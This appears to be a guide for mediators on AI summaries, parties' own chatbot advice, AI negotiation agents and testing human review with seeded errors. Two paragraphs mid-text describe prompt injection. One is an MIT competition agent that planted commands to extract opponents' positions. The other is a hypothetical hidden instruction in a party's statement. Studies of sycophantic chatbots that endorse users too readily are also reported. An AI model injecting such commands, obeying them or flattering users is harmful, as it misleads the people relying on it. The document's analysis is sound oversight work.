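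| Sycophancy | A model that argues the other side | It can make a weak case look strong |
| False precision | A second person who writes down an estimate first | Nobody knows the correct figure |
| Advice without context | The party concerned, asked about its situation and goals | It may not know what matters to the other side |

The experiments support parts of this table, such as keeping human judgements independent and not counting models' votes. The pairing of each error with a check is based mostly on reasoning about causes. A mediator with time for only one extra check should usually ask the parties, because this takes a few minutes and they know facts that no other reviewer has. In the river dispute, she would still need the colleague, since Sarro's delegate might forget the clinic too.

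## When parties and their advisers bring AI analysis to the table

Parties can correct a mediator's AI summary, but they may also bring AI analysis of their own. The mediator didn't choose the tool, hasn't seen what the party asked it, and may not know that the party used AI. She also can't make a party or a lawyer check their analysis against the file, as she can check her own briefing.

### From a one-sided question to a firmer demand

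An invented employment dispute shows how this can go wrong. A shop manager loses her job a month after complaining about unpaid overtime. She has no lawyer, so she asks a chatbot what her claim is worth. She describes the complaint but leaves out two written warnings for lateness because she thinks they were unfair. The chatbot replies that she has a strong case and a 70% chance of winning $100,000, so she should expect about $70,000.

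Suppose the warnings cut her real chance of winning to 35%. Ignoring legal costs, her claim is then worth $35,000. The employer would pay up to $45,000 to avoid a trial, so if she insists on $70,000, no deal is possible. The 70% estimate may have been fair for the facts she gave, but a lawyer would probably have asked to see the dismissal letter.

Researchers have measured only some of these steps, and not in legal disputes.

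| Step | Measured or supposed? |
|---|---|
| She leaves out facts that hurt her case | Supposed |
| The chatbot agrees with her | Measured for personal conflicts |
| The answer contains a number that she adopts | Supposed, though the Greek teachers' grades stayed close to a number they had seen |
| She becomes surer that she is right | Measured for personal conflicts |
| She demands more | Supposed, though Bergen and Kraus's students rated their issues as more important after talking to the software |
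| The talks fail | Supposed |

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of messages. Half talked to a version that tended to take their side, about as often as commercial models do, and half to a version that didn't.

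Participants who talked to the agreeable version rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so a mediator can infer little about the quality of a chatbot's advice from a party's confidence in it. The agreeable version also mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may explain part of the effect.

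The conflicts were fairly minor, and Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not what they did. Both groups talked to an AI, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot does more harm than a loyal friend. The results probably apply best to family mediation, where an apology or a change in behaviour may be part of the agreement. They are less useful for predicting whether a company will accept $2 million for a late hotel.

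Both sides can make the same mistake. If the employer's chatbot also gives its side a 70% chance of winning, the two sides' chances add up to 140%, so at least one estimate is wrong. A mediator who privately asks each side for its odds can discover the conflict without knowing which estimate is wrong. She needs permission before telling either side the total, because that side could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

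### Parties without a lawyer

Practitioners worry most about parties like the shop manager. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, published by the American Arbitration Association, includes interviews with two law students who had mediated live cases in a clinic at Ohio State University. One of them, Ethan Bowers, argues that people who represent themselves are especially exposed to AI hallucinations because they often don't know where to check a legal claim. He adds that AI sycophancy may encourage them to adopt unreasonable positions and become entrenched. Both students fear that people will trust AI work because it looks good.

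This argument comes from two people with limited experience, and neither measured how often this happens. It is also unclear what the shop manager would have done without the chatbot. If she would otherwise have had no advice, a chatbot that tells her about a filing deadline could be worth having, even if its estimate of her claim is too high. The danger is greatest when she treats the estimate as a lawyer's opinion and turns down an offer because of it.

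Having a lawyer helps only if the lawyer checks the AI's work. A lawyer who pastes the client's account into a chatbot gets an answer that doesn't account for the facts the client left out, and the client may trust that answer more because it came from a professional.

### Professional negotiators

Professional negotiators may ask for a one-sided answer on purpose. TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* reports remarks that Kirill Dmitriev, Russia's special presidential envoy for investment and economic cooperation, made at a technology conference in Moscow on 27 November 2026. He said a negotiator could show AI a possible diplomatic agreement and ask, "How can this agreement better reflect Russia's stance?" He said the AI could also supply stronger arguments for Russia's concerns.

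Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* quotes him as also saying that it is crucial to verify the results every time and that leaving everything to AI would be very dangerous.

Dmitriev is one of the Kremlin's main contacts with the American envoys in the talks on Ukraine. The Romanian news site Gândul reports that he did not specify whether he had used AI in those talks. 24 Kanal's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026) claims in its headline that he consults AI about the peace deal, but the remarks it quotes are general.

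The request he described is proper, since a negotiator's job is to argue for one side. Its main risk is that his team, if they read only the strengthened arguments, might overestimate how persuasive those arguments are to anyone else. The usual verification would do little about this, because a draft can be accurate in every sentence and still be unacceptable to Ukraine. A second prompt asking for Ukraine's best objections would be a more useful check.

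Humanitarian negotiators have described their use of AI in more detail. They are parties to the talks rather than mediators, because they negotiate with governments and armed groups to reach people who need aid, for example by getting a food convoy through a checkpoint. In *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024), Ma, Su and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in a standard planning template that lists what the two sides agree and disagree on. Its answers scored 0.93 out of 1 for similarity in meaning with those of experienced negotiators. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because such scores mostly reflect whether two texts cover the same subject. For example, "the guards may enter the clinic" and "the guards may not enter the clinic" would probably also score highly.

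In a later study, *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) watched 18 negotiators plan for real, anonymised cases. Ten of them pasted the entire case file into ChatGPT and hoped for a complete answer in one go. In a hostage case, ChatGPT gave the rescue of kidnapped aid workers low priority. Participants complained that it always sounded certain and never asked about missing information. One participant who works in Japan said that advice to seek public support might suit the United States but would fail in Japan, where people distrust nonprofits.

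The negotiators tolerated these errors because they already check information with colleagues and local contacts. One wasn't bothered by disputed facts, but would worry if both sides wrongly believed they agreed on a fact. The negotiators were more concerned about novices, who might not notice a wrong answer. Most of these safeguards depend on colleagues, which the shop manager doesn't have.

Ma and colleagues did not test whether the checks work. The negotiators' confidence may be justified, but experienced radiologists misread mammograms after wrong AI advice, which is a reason to doubt it. The interviews also suggest that negotiators become less careful about what they share with ChatGPT as they grow comfortable with it, and a leak in this work can endanger lives.

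The participants preferred a tool that showed them possible compromises and the risks of each, and left the choice to them. That makes sense for parties too, because a list of options doesn't give them a single number to become attached to. However, every participant tried ChatGPT first and the researchers' own tool second, so practice or politeness may explain some of the preference.

### When one side has the better tool

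*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one side has a weaker AI. AI agents, software that negotiates by itself, bargained over the prices of electronics, vehicles and property. The baseline was the price reached when two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained with each other. Compared with that baseline, weaker models got 7% to 14% less when selling to DeepSeek-R1 and paid 1% to 2% more when buying from it.

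McLaughlin describes the 14% as a loss of profit, but it is the fall in the average price, so the loss of profit would be larger. If an item costs the seller $80 and sells for $86 instead of $100, the price falls by 14% and the profit by 70%.

Weaker agents also overpaid. The worst agent agreed to pay more than its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Some agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then accepted an offer above the retail price. A party who lets an agent bargain for her should therefore think carefully before telling it the most she would pay.

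The weak models included GPT-3.5, which was already years old, so the gap between free and paid chatbots today may be smaller. There was also no person who could step in, whereas a party in mediation can reject bad advice.

Giving both sides the same model would not make them equal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, so the differences in results across about 120,000 negotiations came largely from the instructions. The agent that won overall prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and protected its plans from the other side. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top for both creating and claiming value.

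The agent that claimed the most for itself used prompt injection, inserting commands into its messages for the other side's AI to obey. These commands made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, but the tactic also made the agent one of the worst rated by its opponents. Its author worked for a company that specialises in AI negotiation for large corporations, and equal access to a model would not remove that advantage in expertise.

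Neither study involved mediation, but prompt injection could in principle affect a mediator even when no AI agents are bargaining. A party could hide an instruction in its written statement for any AI that reads it to call the claim strong, and the mediator's software might follow it. People who read only the printed statement wouldn't be affected.

It is also unclear how much of an AI's advantage remains when people make the decisions. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that most evidence on people working with AI comes from tasks with one user and one system, where nobody else's choices affect the result. In mediation, a party's advantage also depends on what the other side does with its own AI.

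### What the mediator can do

The gentlest response is to ask what the number is based on. The mediator could ask the shop manager what she told the chatbot, what chance of winning it assumed, and how the $70,000 would change if that chance were lower. This leaves the decision with the manager and doesn't require the mediator to have an opinion. But the questions can still hint that the mediator thinks the figure is too high, and a tired party may feel pressured by the fifth one. Asking the employer the same questions can make the hint weaker.

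The manager could also give the other side's facts to the same chatbot. She should start a new conversation and describe the dispute as one between A and B without revealing which of them she is, so that the chatbot cannot tilt its estimate in her favor. If the estimate drops to $35,000, she has found this out for herself, which is better for her autonomy than hearing it from the mediator. But a mediator who hands her the employer's arguments can look like the employer's messenger, and the mediator must use only facts that both sides already share. The manager may also trust the second number as uncritically as the first.

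#### Requiring disclosure

Tribunals already require some disclosure of AI use. The Canada Industrial Relations Board's Policy No. 12, *Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Parties* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. A party who uses AI to draft, research or translate a document for the Board must declare this in the document's first paragraph, name the tool, explain how and when they used it, and identify the parts it generated. Parties may not use generative AI to create evidence such as witness statements. If they break the rules, the Board can reject the document or dismiss the case. Law360 Canada counts nineteen bodies in Canada that require parties to disclose AI use.

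The policy covers documents sent to the Board, so it wouldn't cover the manager's conversation with a chatbot at home. A mediator could partly fill this gap by asking each party to show her, in private, what they asked the chatbot and what it answered. The question is often more revealing than the answer because it shows which facts the party left out.

Disclosure can harm both neutrality and autonomy. A chat may contain a party's lowest acceptable offer or advice from a lawyer, so a party should be free to refuse to share it. If the other side sees the declaration, it may discount the whole statement, which is unfair to someone who only used AI to translate it. A mediator can't dismiss a case, so she can enforce a disclosure rule only by declining to continue, which would hurt both parties. McLaughlin also points out that knowing the other side uses AI doesn't give a party an equivalent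 tool.

#### Offering the same tool, or a break

McLaughlin asks whether both sides should have the same access to AI, whether someone should restrict it, or whether the market should decide. A mediator can offer both sides the same tool, but the competition at MIT suggests that the party who writes better instructions will still gain more. She could narrow the gap by having the parties agree on one question and read the answer together. But if the tool is wrong, both sides will share the error, and they may blame her for choosing that tool. A party who has paid for a better tool may reasonably refuse to give it up, and she can't stop anyone from consulting AI on a phone in the corridor.

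Adjourning so that the parties can get advice respects their autonomy most, since the manager's own adviser can tell her what the mediator shouldn't. At $400, an hour with an employment lawyer would cost just over 1% of a $35,000 claim. But the manager may not have $400, and delay usually favours whoever holds the money. Telling only her to see a lawyer would also suggest to the employer that her case is weak. The mediator should therefore offer the break to both sides and let either decline the advice.

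#### Is correcting a party taking sides?

One could object that all of this is partisan. If the mediator persuades the manager to lower her demand, the employer pays less than she wanted, and the manager did not hire the mediator to argue against her.

The objection is weaker when a party's figure is too high, because without a correction both sides may lose a deal they would prefer to a trial. It is much stronger when the figure is too low. Suppose the chatbot had told the manager that her claim was worth only $15,000. The employer would gladly pay that, and the talks would succeed without any help. If the mediator questioned the figure, the employer might have to pay another $20,000. Yet if she questions only figures that prevent a settlement, she will regularly lower claimants' expectations and never raise them.

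The mediator can avoid that by asking both sides the same questions about every important figure, whether it is high or low and whether it came from a chatbot or a lawyer. The employer's lawyer will have answers ready and the manager may not, which is a reason to give the manager more time but not to supply her with answers.

Facts that anyone can look up are different. If the manager relies on a court decision that doesn't exist, the mediator can say she couldn't find it and ask the manager to check, as she would with the employer. Letting the manager bargain on the basis of an invented case doesn't support her autonomy.

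## Testing whether the review works

A mediation centre can require page references, second readers and name swaps and still not know whether its mediators catch errors. The easiest figure to collect is how often they change the AI's output, but that doesn't show how many errors they miss. If reviewers correct 20 entries out of 1,000, they may have caught every error, or the software may have made 200 errors and they missed 180. Similarly, staff in SIMC's pilot found no mistakes in MAIA's annotations, which could mean either that the tool was very accurate or that the staff missed errors.

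*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of finding out whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the reviewer has learned about automation bias, or researchers can watch reviewers at work and see whether they detect and override wrong outputs. A checklist takes little effort, but a review can meet every item on it and still catch no errors. An experiment tests directly whether reviewers catch errors, but it takes time and expertise, and its results may not apply elsewhere. A mediation centre can run a small experiment with one case file and a list of errors.

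### Planting errors in a test file

The centre should never plant errors in a live case, because a mediator who misses one could repeat it to a party. A closed case is safer, but the parties handed over their documents to settle a dispute, so the centre needs their permission to use the file for a test. It should also decide beforehand whom to tell if the test uncovers a real mistake that affected the settlement. An invented file avoids both problems, though it will probably be tidier than a real one.

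Suppose the centre invents a file like the hotel's and has its usual software summarise it. A colleague who won't take the test adds 20 errors to the summary and keeps a list of them. For example, she changes a date, credits the owner with something the builder said, and deletes the entry about the site manager's email. A mediator then reviews the summary with the same documents and time as in a live case.

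If he finds 13 of the 20 errors, his catch rate is 65%. Twenty errors is a small sample, so the 95% interval, the range of true catch rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 43% to 82%. Finding 65 out of 100 would narrow it to between 55% and 74%.

The summary will also contain the software's own errors. Suppose the mediator finds six of these. If he catches real errors at the same rate as seeded ones, the summary contained about 6 / 0.65 ≈ 9, and about 3 remain. This estimate is rough. At a catch rate of 82%, about one would remain, and at 43%, about eight.

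The average can also hide a serious weakness, so the centre should count each type of error separately. The 13 might break down like this:

| Seeded error | Planted | Found | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date, sum or source | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| True statement that misleads without its context | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Missing document | 6 | 2 | 33% |

If all six real errors the review caught had been missing documents, a catch rate of 33% would imply that 18 documents were missing and 12 had not been found. But that rate comes from catching two of six seeded omissions, a result consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 70%. The centre would need to seed more omissions before it could rely on the 33% figure.

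### Making the test as hard as the real work

All these estimates assume that seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. Errors taken from the team's record of corrections look realistic, but they are probably too easy to find, because the record contains only errors that somebody caught. The centre can add harder errors by having someone reread a closed file in full and note what the original reviewer missed.

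A summary with 20 errors also has unrealistically many, and people miss more when there is less to find. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments have raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40% just by making the targets rarer. These experiments involved searching images, and the size of the effect may differ for prose. But a mediator who has found five errors on the first page will surely read the second more carefully than he would in a normal briefing.

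The centre can spread the seeded errors across its mediators. If it has ten mediators, it could give each of them two files, with an average of one error per file and some files left clean. At two hours per review, that takes four hours of each person's time and gives 20 results. The centre would learn how well its procedure works, but almost nothing about any individual mediator.

#### Framing bias needs a different test

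Seeded errors are a poor test of whether reviewers catch framing bias, because people may not agree on what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that detecting unfairness requires choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose a summary gives nine lines to the owner's complaints and three to the builder's. This is unfair if both sides should get equal space, but fair if space should match the number of complaints and the owner made three times as many. A reviewer who leaves the summary unchanged may have missed the imbalance or may prefer the second standard.

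Planted slant also tends to be more obvious than real slant. A colleague can change "said" to "alleged" in one sentence and check whether the reviewer notices. In a real summary, the slant may come from the order of the paragraphs and from which facts the software left out, so there is no single word to find. A high catch rate for altered verbs would therefore overstate how well reviewers detect slant in real summaries.

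The centre can measure the effect of the slant instead. It prepares two accurate summaries of the same file, one favouring the builder and the other the owner. Half the mediators review each version, then estimate the builder's chance of winning in court. If the average estimate is 60% in the group whose summary favoured the builder and 45% in the other, the slant probably influenced them. This resembles the hiring experiment, in which people's choices revealed a bias that they had not corrected. With only ten or twelve mediators, the test could detect only a large difference.

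### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two people who review the same summary separately can estimate how many errors they both missed, without seeding any errors. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 8 of the second's 10 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If his 12 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 15. The general formula is:

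Estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so about 1 remains. The centre can use this method on the software's real errors in a closed case, so nobody has to invent realistic ones. The estimate is sensitive to small changes, though. If only six errors had appeared on both lists, it would be 20 errors, with 16 found and 4 remaining.

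The method assumes that one reviewer finding an error doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. Shared blind spots break that assumption. Suppose the summary contains six more errors that neither person would notice, such as missing facts about workers' housing that two construction lawyers wouldn't think to look for. Their lists would be the same and the formula would still give 15, although the true total is 21 and 7 are still unfound. This is a realistic worry. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier research on visual searches in which two people tended to miss the same targets.

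The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer checks mostly dates and the other mostly legal claims, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will give a high count of missed errors even if there are few. Both should therefore review the whole summary.

A few seeded errors can show whether the two reviewers share blind spots. If each misses 7 out of 20 and their misses are unrelated, they should miss about 2.5 of the same errors (0.35 × 0.35 × 20). If they miss the same six, the centre should treat the estimate of one remaining error as a minimum and choose a second reviewer with a different background.

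### Telling skill from readiness to object

A reviewer who rejects every claim has a catch rate of 100%, so the centre also has to count false alarms, as Beck and colleagues did. Signal detection theory uses both measures to separate a reviewer's ability to tell right claims from wrong ones from her readiness to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose applying the theory to human oversight of AI.

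The theory treats each claim as giving the reviewer some impression that it might be wrong. Wrong claims give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. She objects whenever the impression passes her personal threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the two groups are for her. Her criterion, written c, is where she puts the threshold. In the simplest version of the theory:

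d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative c means that she objects readily. Suppose two reviewers, Anna and Ben, each check 120 claims, 20 of which are wrong:

| | Anna | Ben |
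|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 13 of 20 (65%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Correct claims rejected | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.03 | 1.09 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.63 | −0.29 |

Ben catches more errors, but Anna is much better at telling wrong claims from correct ones. If she objected as readily as Ben, who objects to 40% of correct claims, the theory predicts she would catch about 96% of the errors.

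The two reviewers therefore need different help. Anna might improve if the centre let her mark a claim as doubtful without having to correct it. Ben needs to get better at recognising errors, perhaps by learning more about construction contracts. But a low d′ isn't always the reviewer's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the ability to detect the relevant cues as a precondition for successful monitoring, and a reviewer can't spot an altered quotation without access to the original letter.

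Ben's approach may still be better before an important session. If each doubt takes 90 seconds to resolve, his 40 false alarms take an hour, but he catches three more errors than Anna. That hour is worthwhile if one of those errors could end the talks.

The calculation works less well for omissions. A summary rightly leaves out countless facts from the file, so there is no fixed list of them against which to count false alarms. For omissions, the centre can report the catch rate and separately count the trivial additions the reviewer asked for.

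### What airports learn from false threats

Airports have run a version of the seeded-error test for years. Threat image projection inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this lets screeners see threats more often, gives them feedback and measures their performance.

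Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected threats were more likely to pass the covert tests. This is good evidence that artificial errors can measure a real skill.

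Screeners found projected threats more often than real test items, so a screener who scores 90% should not expect to find 90% of actual threats. Mediators' scores on seeded errors may be too high for the same reason. Screeners' scores also rose over four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. A mediation centre that reuses its test file would have the same problem.

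Telling good screeners from poor ones with a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison, took about 100 projected threats per person, as long as the average score stayed below 90%. Reaching 0.8, which experts recommend when a score has consequences for someone, took 214 on average. A mediator who reviewed 20 seeded errors a year would need five years to reach 100, so mediation centres should not use these tests to rank or punish individual mediators.

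#### Do planted errors keep people alert?

Regularly planting errors might also make reviewers more attentive, but the evidence is mixed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens of letters for rare targets. In one experiment, adding extra screens that always contained a target raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at letters that resembled the targets they had seen most often on the extra screens, but didn't inspect more letters before giving up.

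In another experiment, the students searched for two kinds of target. When the extra screens contained only one kind, they got no better at finding the other. If this applies to reading, a centre that plants only wrong dates will train its mediators to find wrong dates, but not to notice slanted wording or a missing email.

Chen and Howe compared planting targets with having two people check each image. One person with planted targets found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. The planted targets mostly made people more willing to object, which could still help a reviewer like Anna. The comparison was demanding because the alternative was a second reader rather than a single unaided reader. The study also had only 13 or 14 initial observers in each condition, so it could easily have missed a modest gain.

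Feedback itself may be useful. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, a 2026 paper whose first experiment involved 595 students, reports that regular feedback can reduce the usual decline in attention during a long task, though the benefit depends on a person's cognitive ability. The timing and content of feedback also matter. Caruso and colleagues describe research in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback on every trial, probably because it kept confirming that no target was present. A mediator who hears after each case that the briefing had no errors might likewise become less willing to object.

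All these experiments used images that people judged in seconds, so they don't show that planted errors would keep a mediator alert while reading a long chronology. Airports can plant threats during real work because the software removes the fake gun as soon as the screener responds, but a mediator may have already mentioned the false date to the owner before learning it was planted. A centre that wants the possible benefit of planted errors should put them in short practice files between cases, with a mix of error types and immediate feedback.

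### Measuring how much reviewers rely on the AI

Some outputs have no errors to count. Nobody can say how many mistakes there are in an estimate that the builder has an 80% chance of winning, but a centre can measure how far it moves the mediator. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, review the measures that researchers have used:

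- Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. It can't distinguish someone who followed the AI from someone who would have given the same answer anyway.
- Switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's.
- Weight of advice is how far a numerical answer moves towards the AI's.

Suppose the mediator writes down an estimate of 50%, sees the AI's estimate of 80%, and changes hers to 74%. Her weight of advice is (74 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.8, meaning she moved four-fifths of the way to the AI's estimate. This could be overreliance or a sensible response to something she had overlooked. To tell the difference, the centre can give some mediators an 80% estimate with sound reasons and others the same estimate based on a contract clause that doesn't exist. Good reviewers should move much less in the second group. If the weight of advice is 0.8 in both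 groups, the mediators are following the number without checking the reasons for it.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the older measures don't suit LLMs well. A mediator may ask a chatbot ten questions, accept half of one answer and adopt its description of the dispute, without deciding whether to accept or reject the AI's advice as a whole. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version, how its influence changes over a conversation, and whether users open the sources. They also recommend controlled studies with planted errors.

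Text that reviewers leave unchanged doesn't show that they failed to check it, because the draft may have been good. A low rate of corrections is ambiguous for the same reason. Opening a source doesn't prove that a reviewer read it, but a reviewer who never opens one is unlikely to be checking carefully.

Their proposal to judge reliance by outcomes is less suitable for mediation. It counts people as over-relying on an LLM if they use it and don't get the result they wanted. A mediator could use an accurate summary, check it properly and still see the talks fail because the builder's bank withdrew. She could also reach a settlement despite a serious error. Testing whether she accepts wrong statements is more informative than counting settlements.

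### Signs that the review has become a formality

A centre can't run a test every week, but its ordinary records can show when it should run one. The following signs deserve attention:

- **Very short approval times.** If a mediator approves a briefing with 40 claims in three minutes, she spent 4.5 seconds on each, too little to open the documents.
- **Identical wording.** If thirty review notes all read "Checked, no issues", they provide no evidence that anyone looked at a particular claim. The same is true if a mediator's own list of issues, which she was supposed to write first, repeats the AI's headings word for word.
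- **No recorded disagreement.** Suppose 1% of claims are wrong and a mediator catches 65% of errors. The chance that she would correct nothing in 20 briefings of 40 claims each is (1 − 0.01 × 0.65)⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. Either the software is better than the centre thinks or the review is worse.

None of these signs is proof. An experienced mediator may approve a short briefing quickly because she read the whole file the day before. A long approval time doesn't guarantee careful review either, since she may have left the page open during lunch. In the blog post *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, behavioralengineer points out that a three-second approval looks identical on a compliance dashboard to one that followed real scrutiny. Recording the time would reveal that difference, but some mediators will wait before clicking once they know the centre is timing them.

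It is therefore better to use these records to decide when to test than to set targets for them. A target of one correction per briefing, for example, would encourage mediators to change harmless words.

### What to do with a poor result

The centre should set its pass mark before the test. In their paper on compliance, Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and people can in hindsight defend whatever they did as the best possible option. The pass mark should depend on how much harm the remaining errors would cause and how many errors mediators make without the software. Some mediators should therefore write their own summaries of the test file, so that the centre can compare them with the reviewed AI summaries.

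Suppose the centre requires its mediators to catch at least 80% of errors, and they find 13 of 20. The interval of 43% to 82% only just includes 80%, so the procedure probably falls short, but the centre can't be sure. If they find 14 of 20 in a second test with new errors, the combined result is 27 of 40, or 68%. The interval then runs from 52% to just under 80%, which gives the centre enough evidence of a shortfall to act on.

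If mediators mostly miss one type of error, the centre can limit what they use the software for. Mediators who catch wrong dates but fail to notice missing documents could still use the software to find passages and fill in dates, while a person decides which events belong in the chronology. If they miss errors only in long files, the centre could limit the software to one set of documents at a time.

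If the centre can remove the cause of the failures, it should change the procedure and test again with a different file. It could give reviewers with a high c an easier way to record doubts. Those with a low d′ may need page references, more time or a colleague who knows the subject. Where possible, the centre should change one thing at a time so that it knows which change helped. It should also repeat the test with each new version of the software, which may make different errors.

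If reviewers still miss errors that could lead to someone losing a home or to renewed fighting, and mediators do better without the tool, the centre should stop using it for that task. For example, it can stop using the tool to estimate settlement ranges but keep using it for chronologies. While test results are poor, the centre should also stop telling parties that human review makes the output reliable.
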